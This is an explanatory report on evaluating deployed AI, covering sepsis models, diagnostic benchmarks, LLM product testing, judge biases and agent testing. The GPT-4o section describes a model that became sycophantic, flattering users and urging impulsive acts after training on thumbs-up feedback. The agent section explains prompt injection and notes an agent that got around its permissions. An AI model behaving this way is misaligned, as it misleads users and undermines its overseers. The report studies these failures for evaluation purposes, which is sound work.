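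Once staff see the alerts, the model can affect its own test results. The four-site study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and the patient had organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. The count also leaves out any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated.

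The error can also make a model look worse than it is. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers before any organ damage appears, the record shows an alert without sepsis, so a useful alert looks like a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues had two reasons to think a large distortion from the first problem was less likely. The rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its earlier level after the switch. Staff had also been receiving alerts from the old version, so the change was smaller than introducing alerts for the first time. Errors in opposite directions could still have cancelled each other out.

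To learn whether a model helps patients, a hospital needs a comparison group. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Epic's original model at MetroHealth. The hospital randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist also received the model's alerts. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks.

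A model that did badly in Michigan seems to have helped in Ohio, which is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its AUC alone. It possibly helped because sepsis is easier to predict in emergency patients or because a pharmacist was there to act on the alert. But the trial was fairly small, took place in one emergency department, and tested the model and the pharmacist together, so we can't tell how much of any benefit came from the model.

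A prospective trial, which enrols patients first and records results as they come in, need not be randomised. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested another eye-screening system on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared its output with the judgement of a specialist reading centre. They fixed the required accuracy in advance, and the system exceeded it, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. The system was able to grade 96% of patients, a rate that could not be measured in Google's test on stored data. The trial had no group without the system, so it measured accuracy in a real clinic but did not show whether screening saved anyone's sight.

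### Monitoring after release, and the regulators

After a trial ends, the hospital may buy a new camera, start treating sicker patients, or change when nurses draw blood. Staff can track the number of alerts, missing inputs and rejected images almost immediately, but tracking accuracy takes longer because they have to wait for patient outcomes. Those outcomes also depend partly on the alerts. If a sepsis model's correct alerts become rarer, the model may have got worse or staff may have got better at preventing sepsis. Turning off the alerts occasionally, or for a randomly chosen group of patients, would help to distinguish between these explanations, but a hospital may reasonably hesitate to withhold alerts it believes are useful.

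Regulators traditionally focused on what happened before sale. The FDA relied on the 2018 trial when it authorised that eye-screening system, the first that could make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. This approach works poorly for models that change after sale. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer lists its planned updates and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application. The plans don't cover changes at the hospital, such as a new camera, which can do just as much damage as changes to the model.

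In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including which measures people relied on, how they detected a decline, and what made them step in. The request suggests that the agency had not settled on a method. In Great Britain, stricter rules have required manufacturers of medical devices since June 2025 to collect data on how their products perform after sale.

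From January 2025, a US health department rule required government-certified suppliers of hospital record software to tell users how they had developed and tested the predictive models they provided. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Under such a rule, Epic's early customers would have learned about the antibiotics, but they still would not have known how well the model would work on their own wards.

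### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Earlier evaluations of medical language models often presented all the facts at once, sometimes with a list of answers to choose from. In the new study, the system had to gather the facts itself, as a doctor does.

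*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI system or a human doctor first reads two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from one to five, with four or more counting as correct. The simulation also adds up the price of the tests, so ordering every test is expensive.

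Doctors often ask for tests that aren't in the published case. At first the gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this hinted that the request was off track, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result that fit the rest of the case. When physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, they flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the grading model on five, mostly because the model's grades were too strict. These reviews are good checks on the test oracle, but they are less informative about whether an invented scan is as ambiguous as a real one, since the gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it writes the result.

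MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The earlier version of the study banned all such references, mainly to prevent physicians from looking up the published cases, and its physicians scored 20%. The ban made the comparison look worse for physicians than it needed to, but MAI-DxO still led by 47 points when they could use references, and that gap is too wide for access to references to explain.

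The physicians were generalists working alone through a text chat. In a hospital, they would have asked a colleague or referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

The journal cases also included no healthy patients and nobody with a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false positives. These matter as much in a clinic as they did for sepsis alerts. If one visitor in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a system wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of the others, it makes about ten false diagnoses for every true one. A system with this fault could still do very well on cases that editors chose because they were hard.

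The *Science* study adds a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. *SDBench*, a page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes one of the benchmark's sources as de-identified hospital records that resemble discharge summaries. This brings the mix of cases closer to ordinary practice. But hospitals write discharge summaries for people they have admitted, so patients who went home with nothing serious are probably still scarce. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a separate study with a different task, in which an OpenAI model working from patients' profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

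Information is also easier to get from a simulated patient than from a real one. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked whether he had, the gatekeeper confirmed it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $795, including the charge for the doctor's visit. An ordinary language model without the added structure ran up $3,431 in costs and got the diagnosis wrong. Asking was the better strategy, but a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser or been too confused to answer. The simulation also left out the pain and risk of a biopsy, the wait for a result, and the possibility that the hospital has no scanner.

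Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date. Real patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If the physicians don't see the system's output, the study will work much like a silent trial. Researchers could use it to measure false positives and to see how well the system performs when patients forget, ramble or leave things out. Testing whether its advice improves treatment would require another trial in which doctors act on that advice.

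## Products built on language models: product teams' checks and a withdrawn ChatGPT update

A hospital that bought Epic's sepsis model could at least run the same formula on its own past records. A company that builds a product on another company's language model usually sends text over the internet and gets text back. It can't inspect the model's parameters or training data, and the supplier can change the model. Many different answers to the same input may also be acceptable.

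### What a product team controls

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave. When somebody asks how many days off they get for moving house, a search program finds the relevant passages in the staff handbook. Ordinary code combines these passages with written instructions, such as "answer only from the handbook". It sends the whole text, called the prompt, to the supplier's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The model returns an answer, and a filter checks it before the employee sees it.

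The team can change the handbook, the search program, the instructions and the filter. It can usually also set the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

Suppliers also replace their models. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) warned that suppliers often updated models without notice. Their case study on detecting toxic comments showed that an update can make a product worse. Suppliers now retire a model version within 12 to 18 months of its general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A product may call the model several times to answer one question, for example to check that the question is safe, rewrite it for the search program and write the answer. The team has to retest each of these calls when the model changes.

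Public tests are of limited help. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 12 practitioners who checked language model systems for demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of social groups. All 12 had rejected public tests as not specific enough to their product. Half were uncomfortable using public test data at all, because the supplier might have trained the model on it. The team with the leave assistant has a similar problem, because no public test covers its handbook.

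### How nineteen practitioners evaluate their products

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. They worked in organisations with anywhere from fewer than five people to more than 500, on products such as clinical notes, legal research and voice controls for cars. Most used a supplier's model without training it further. The researchers sorted their work into ten activities.

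| Activity | Practitioners, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Trying the product informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning vague aims into qualities they can assess | 14 |
| Choosing practical measures | 14 |
| Making one-off methods reusable | 11 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
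| Recording and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

In a vibe check, somebody tries the product and judges the answers by feel. Most practitioners had trouble describing how they did this. One, who was building a creative writing assistant, ran similar prompts for different characters, read the results aloud, and scored each one in a very large spreadsheet. Another, who worked on tools for law enforcement, first tried a few prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many more answers with different models and settings and asked users to rate them.

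Nearly everyone collected feedback from users, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but several doubted that the buttons were very useful. A legal research tool can go wrong in several ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Watching people use the product was more informative. In one session, a voice system did something only loosely related to the request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done exactly what was asked.

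Automated tests were common but not well regarded. Some teams used public rankings to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a full set of standard benchmarks on its product. One practitioner called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" in that context.

### Results that do not lead to a repair

The practitioners also described five kinds of difficulty. Ten had trouble agreeing on the aims of an evaluation, 13 on what a good answer was, and 13 on which method to use. Ten lacked the equipment, stable software or people to carry it out. The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 reported, was not knowing what to change once they had results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

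One team measured "groundedness", or how well the documents provided by its customers supported an answer. The team chose this measure partly because colleagues objected to it least. When a practitioner asked the developers what they would do about a score of 0.5, they had no plan beyond watching for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score.

The leave assistant may score low because the search program found the wrong passage, the handbook contradicts itself, or the model did not use the passage it received. The team can distinguish some of these causes by pasting the right passage into the prompt. If the answer is now correct, the search program probably found the wrong passage. If the answer is still wrong, the team can change only the instructions and try again.

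Van der Maden and colleagues recommend, among other strategies, that developers change one that a time. They also suggest listing, for each part of the product, its most likely failure, how developers would notice it and what they could adjust. These suggestions are sensible and based on the interviews, but nobody tested them in a trial. Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults caused by a combination of settings.

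Feedback from people can be just as hard to act on. A young Black woman who tried a training chatbot found it patronising, which its developers hadn't noticed. They accepted the criticism, but couldn't tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the character they had told the model to play.

### Similar problems at Microsoft

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied Microsoft, which has plenty of staff and tools. Small teams might struggle simply because they lack both. The researchers interviewed 26 people who put language models into the company's products, then sent a survey to 12,878 of its practitioners. They received 332 responses, 182 of them to the part about language models.

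Of those who answered, 76.6% reported manual effort, 46.5% said the choice of measures tended to be ad hoc, and 36.3% said teams lacked proper evaluation or did it inconsistently. The 76.6% is a share of respondents, although van der Maden and colleagues cite it as a share of effort. Because the response rate was below 3%, the percentages are at best a rough guide to practice at Microsoft in 2024.

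The oracle problem came up at Microsoft too. One interviewee said the hardest thing was answering "What is a bug?", which caused many arguments. Another had to explain to engineers who were used to tests that must all pass that 63 failures on a benchmark could be acceptable.

The company's main advantage was how it released products. Every interviewed team released in stages, starting with colleagues and gradually widening to the public. After a model change, one engineer's team had to repeat its offline tests, try to provoke harmful answers, get approval from an internal safety board and then run an A/B test. About 37% of respondents had used A/B tests to compare versions, and none of them found the method useless.

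Privacy rules made live use harder to study, because developers often weren't allowed to read customers' conversations. Some teams had a language model read the conversations instead and report only a score. Developers could then see when quality fell, but they had little to help them find the cause because they couldn't read the bad answers.

### Turning failures into tests

Product teams often start without a test set and build one from the failures they come across. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports from interviews with five practitioners that colleagues and early users kept finding unexpected cases. The practitioners added rules to the prompt for these, but often kept the test cases informally.

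Lee and Kahng built a tool to make this more systematic. It suggests questions that the current instructions may not settle and runs them through the model. When the user marks an answer as wrong and writes a short reason, the tool generates similar questions to label. The user then revises the prompt and compares the old and new answers. All the labelled questions stay in the test set.

The similar questions matter because a team can easily fix one case and nothing else. If the leave assistant gives the wrong number of days for moving house, the team could add the right number to the prompt. The assistant would then answer that question correctly, but it might still confuse permanent staff with contractors on every other kind of leave. In a study with 16 people, Lee and Kahng's tool led to more specific instructions and larger test sets than a baseline did. The short laboratory study can't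 show whether the resulting products failed less often in use.

A test set made of past failures contains too many hard questions to show the error rate in live use. The team needs a separate random sample of real questions to measure that rate.

Someone also has to decide which answers are right, and 15 of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden's study brought in experts such as lawyers or interior designers. An HR specialist, for example, can explain that an answer about leave is right for permanent staff but wrong for contractors, which is more useful than a low score alone.

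However, experts may change their standards as they read. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. The specialist might at first accept any answer with the right number of days, then decide after 50 answers that it must also mention the manager's approval. The specialist then has to regrade the first 50 by the new standard.

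### Repeating the tests when the model changes

If a supplier offers a fixed version of a model, a team can request it to delay changes until the supplier retires that version. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a compact set of regression tests that includes past failures, and rerunning it after any change to the supplier, the model version, the prompt, the search method or a large part of the documents. For the leave assistant, the tests would check that the number of days is still right and that the assistant still refuses to discuss a colleague's sick leave, but would allow the wording to differ.

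Some updates arrive without a new version number, so a team also needs to run a few tests on a schedule. In the Microsoft survey, 29.6% had automated their offline tests to run this way. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose that teams block an update unless it meets set standards in each area of risk. In their exploratory trials, targeted tests found regressions that did not show up in overall scores.

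If the new model fixes ten failures and introduces six, its total score will be higher but won't show the six new failures, which could all concern sick leave. Some of the six may be due to chance, though. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on models with published parameters, in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed.

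Whether an update counts as a regression can depend on the scoring rule. On a benchmark for following instructions, the same study found that one update lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under loose scoring. A person reading an answer may not care about a small departure from the requested format, but a program that processes the answer may crash.

### Asking a question more than once

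Even the strongest current models are less consistent than you would expect from their scores on a single try. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across its variants and repeated tries. Other models did much worse. The least consistent one in the main comparison scored 18.6% by this standard, although it scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough.

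A product team would be wrong to expect the same failure rates, because the benchmark contains a larger share of difficult questions than ordinary use does. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less to an assistant that handles only text.

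Suppose two assistants each answer 97 of 100 questions correctly. The first always fails the same three questions, while the second has a 3% chance of failing each question. Over ten runs, the first will answer 97 questions correctly every time, but the second will do so for only about 74. The first assistant's developers should study the three questions it fails. The second assistant's failures are spread across the whole product, and it would complete a task that needs 20 correct answers in a row, as an agent's task may, only about 54% of the time.

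By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, a team needs to run a question about 60 times without a failure to be reasonably sure that the model fails it less than one time in 20. For 200 questions, that means grading 12,000 answers, so a team may have to repeat only the questions where a mistake would be serious.

### Language models as judges

Many teams use a second large language model (LLM) as a grader, a method called LLM-as-judge. For the leave assistant, a team might give the judge the question, the handbook passage and the answer, and ask it whether the passage supports the answer. About half of the respondents in the Microsoft survey had used such a method, and only 3.3% had tried it without finding it useful. Even so, 65.6% agreed that evaluations by language models were unreliable. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using a judge to check the syntax of code, which ordinary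 software can do exactly.

Judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or answers that the same model wrote. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these preferences in five models from 2024 and 2025. To test for formatting bias, Soumik made pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. A fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted answer minus the share in which it preferred the plain one.

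The score was 0.76 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to choose between the answers in 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Three of the judges preferred longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. The order of the answers hardly affected any of their verdicts. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that some were still sensitive to order. A team can't assume that its judge has the same biases as another team's, or that a newer model has none.

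A common remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik combined this with a request for step-by-step reasons and scores on five criteria. The best judge's verdicts then matched human verdicts in 71% of 400 comparisons, each of which could end in a win for either answer or a tie.

To find out how far to trust a judge, a team has people and the judge grade the same sample of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the judge like a medical test, with a sensitivity and a specificity. Let *a* be the share of good answers that the judge passes, *b* the share of bad answers that it passes by mistake, and *g* the true share of good answers. Then:

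share passed = a × g + b × (1 − g), so g = (share passed − b) / (a − b)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 66% of the leave assistant's answers, the corrected estimate of the share that are good is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%.

Now suppose the supplier releases a model that is no more accurate but uses more bullet points. These lead the judge to pass 50% of the bad answers, so it passes 0.9 × 60% + 0.5 × 40%, or 74%, of all answers. The team would see an eight-point improvement although the answers are no better. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human grades to correct the scores of different models without good justification.

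The correction also needs enough human grades. If people graded only 40 bad answers, the 30% could easily be anywhere from 16% to 44%, and the corrected 60% anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The model behind the judge may also change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that newer models, when judging search results, got some cases wrong that older ones had got right, especially after a major overhaul. After a model change, the team has to check the judge against people again before comparing this month's score with last month's.

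### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Despite having full access to its own model, expert testers and a very large number of users, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company published two accounts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came first and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explains how the company tested updates:

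1. In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
2. Internal experts spent time talking to the model. OpenAI, too, called these sessions vibe checks.
3. Safety evaluations looked mainly at harm by malicious users, and also at answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result could block a release.
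4. In a small A/B test, OpenAI compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with a mixture of reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

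The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

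The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, then used thumbs-up ratings as part of the evidence that the model had improved. A user may also enjoy being told that quitting a job on the spot is brave, then regret quitting a month later, after the test has ended. Because an A/B test compares averages, a slight increase in many users' satisfaction can outweigh the harm to a few whom the model encourages to do something dangerous.

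OpenAI had good test results and a vague warning. It released the update because users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT sends to the model, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

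OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. OpenAI had expected the withdrawn update to have a subtle effect and had not announced it in advance. An announcement would have helped anyone trying to work out why ChatGPT was behaving differently.

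Both accounts come from the company and omit figures that an outsider would need to judge the decision, such as the number of users in the A/B test, how many testers had concerns, and how often testers had felt that earlier updates were slightly off. If testers said so about every release, their warning in April deserved much less weight than if they rarely did, and ignoring it was more understandable than it looks now.

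### Whether informal judgement is a stopgap

Many practitioners are embarrassed by their vibe checks, and one of van der Maden's interviewees called their team's methods "not at all scientific". Earlier research mostly treated such checks as a burden or a temporary phase until better measures arrived, but van der Maden and colleagues think teams will continue to need them. A general-purpose model has no specification for a particular product, its answers vary, people legitimately disagree about quality, and a score often doesn't show what to fix.

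They point out that practitioners in several studies, including some at Microsoft, relied on personal judgement. This is fairly weak evidence that personal judgement is necessary, because people would also rely on it if they lacked time or good tools. Eleven of the 19 were also trying to make their informal methods more systematic. The argument from disagreement about quality is stronger. A language model can apply the rule "don't be patronising" to thousands of answers, but somebody first has to notice that the chatbot is patronising and decide that it matters.

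The GPT-4o update is good evidence that informal checks can find a problem that formal tests miss. It also shows how easily a company can overrule those checks. Testers' impression that the model was "slightly off" came with no threshold for blocking a release, and the measured results were favourable. Now that OpenAI knows about sycophancy, it can test for it automatically in every release, but it will still need people to notice problems that nobody has thought to measure.

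For a known fault, vibe checks are a poor substitute for a regression test. Someone who tries 20 questions has an 82% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 answers, and is unlikely to remember how the previous version answered all 20. Teams could also have testers write down their concerns before seeing any scores, then later check which ones users confirmed. After several releases, a team would have some idea of how seriously to take a tester's warning that a model seems "slightly off".

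## Software agents: why most teams rely on human checks

Suppose the company now wants its leave assistant to book leave as well. The assistant looks up an employee's remaining days, checks the team calendar, files a request and emails the manager. This makes it an agent. It can file a request for the wrong week and still report that everything is in order, so testers have to check the calendar and the personnel records as well as the reply.

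Testers also can't expect one fixed sequence of steps, since the agent may reasonably check the calendar before or after the balance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends recording the agent's trajectory, meaning its reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' responses. Many failures show up only in this record. For example, an agent may book the right week by luck, without checking the balance.

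### What teams with working agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned deployed agents, meaning those in full production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of these respondents answered the one about evaluation methods, which allowed more than one choice.

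| Method | Respondents, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 23 (74%) |
| A language model grades the outputs (LLM-as-judge) | 16 (52%) |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 13 (42%) |

The 74% figure for human evaluation comes from only 31 answers, so even a random sample would give a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through events, an online course and their professional networks. They also say these teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so the result shows only that the teams use it.

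The interviews are better evidence that teams rely mainly on human checks. Experts helped write test answers during development, and people often made the final decision in live use. At one company, an agent suggests fixes for faults in running computer systems, and engineers decide whether to apply them. Another team used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people check answers. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and the team sent low-confidence answers to an expert. Some teams also had experts check a random sample of the high-confidence answers, which can reveal mistakes that checking only low-confidence answers would miss. The company that looked for forged documents did no such check on the uploads its model classified as genuine.

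### Why most teams had no benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring instead. Of the other five, one had experts label a set from scratch, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The teams gave three main reasons:

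- **Private data.** Regulated industries have little public data to build a test from. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own.
- **Client-specific tasks.** A company that makes voice agents gives each client different tools and dialogue suited to the local language, so a test for one client doesn't fit the next.
- **Late feedback.** A team whose agent prepares requests for medical insurance approval may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

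Coding agents are an exception to the last point, because a team can compile the code and run its tests within minutes.

Private data and client-specific tasks would make a public benchmark of little use, but they are weaker reasons for having no test set. A team could save 50 past requests from each large client, much as the four teams did with their logs and tickets. Late feedback is a harder problem, because a saved request isn't much use as a test until somebody knows the correct outcome. An expert can judge the result before that feedback arrives, which is one reason teams rely on human checks.

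### Limiting the agent

Teams also compensated for weak tests by restricting what the agent could do. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Developers on 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks.

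A short calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, failures are independent, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then 0.98^n:

| Steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |

Real agents can do better or worse than these assumptions imply. An agent may notice a failed step and try again, or it may misread the request at the start and get everything after that wrong. Huo and colleagues point out that a bad decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50, when many other decisions depend on it. If a person checks the work after step 10, the mistake has less time to spread.

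Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study limited their agents' access. Six let their agents read data but not change anything. Three ran agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from real systems. One of these agents rewrites old code in a mirrored copy of the system, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass software checks. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

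These restrictions reduce the damage from a mistake but don't show how often mistakes happen. Human approval depends on how carefully the person reviews each suggestion. An engineer who has approved 200 sensible suggestions may not read the next one closely, a problem that also arose with Uber's test drivers. The study reports how many teams use human checks but not how many errors those checks catch. Its figures date from 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so teams may now allow agents more steps.

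### What the test code covers

Four studies of open-source agents examine test code instead of asking developers about it. Hasan, Li and colleagues sorted tests by the part of the agent they exercise (*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, 2025). Dai, Openja and colleagues searched whole projects for different kinds of tests and safeguards (*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, 2026). Xiong, Ge and colleagues ran the tests and measured how much of the code they reached (*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, 2026). The fourth study is Tangent. Huo and colleagues summarise its results, and one of them also worked on the study.

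| Study | Sample | More often tested | Less often tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 39 frameworks for building agents, 439 applications | Tools and workflows: over 70% of testing effort | The model's planning: under 5%; prompts: about 1% |
| Dai and colleagues | 157 GitHub projects, May 2026 | Ordinary software tests: in 87.3% of projects | Malicious instructions and similar attacks: in 5.1% |
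| Xiong and colleagues | Ten widely used agents | All code: 49% of lines run | Code that handles the model's output: 44% of lines run |
| Tangent | Open-source agent projects | What the agent does | Security, speed, privacy and similar qualities: 7–8% of tests |

Dai and colleagues found tests related to security or safety in 60.5% of projects. This figure can't be compared directly with Tangent's 7–8% because the two measure different things. A project with one security test among a hundred others counts fully in the first figure and hardly at all in the second.

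Hasan and colleagues found that developers mostly test the predictable parts, such as the code that calls a tool. For the model's output, they often use looser checks, such as whether a reply contains a certain item rather than whether it matches a whole sentence. The lack of prompt tests is riskier. In an invented example, a user tells a smart-home agent, "It's too dark to read", and the agent turns on the lights. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead, but the tests for the tool that controls the lights still pass because the tool itself still works.

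Few projects test for malicious instructions, which is also a concern. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which such outside content might influence a later action, and 97.8% of them had no tests for prompt injection. Safeguards were more common. Of 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had some form of isolation. The researchers checked whether the code contained these safeguards but didn't test whether they worked.

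Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the code that handles the model's output, a method called mutation testing. If a program still passes all its tests after somebody changes a "less than" to a "greater than", the tests have missed a fault. Existing tests caught 33.6% of the planted faults on average, ranging from 3.6% for RD-Agent, which automates data research, to 70.9% for the coding agent Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable stand-ins for the model and its surroundings, so they could easily set up many situations.

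These findings broadly fit the interviews, in which people judged the agent's decisions while software checked the more predictable parts, but they probably understate how much developers test those decisions. Hasan and colleagues studied unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so they may have missed benchmark runs kept elsewhere. About half of the projects in Dai's study contained evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks. Like the earlier GitHub study, these studies leave out companies' private tests.

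### A scoring error in an agent benchmark

A team that has a benchmark also depends on the program that scores it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault in 4,320 scored runs on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In the part Chen used, a language model plays a shop's customer, and the agent uses tools that change the shop's database. The scoring function checks whether the final database matches the one a reference solution would produce, and whether the agent told the customer the required facts.

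The function resets the database and carries out the reference solution to work out what the database should look like, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This causes no error in τ-bench's own program, which uses the function's first, correct result. But Chen's program scored each run again after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the program was comparing that solution with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

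Chen corrected the scores by replaying every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 responses matched the recorded ones, which is strong evidence that the replay was accurate.

| Agent's model | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |
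| All four | 94.3% | 65.5% |

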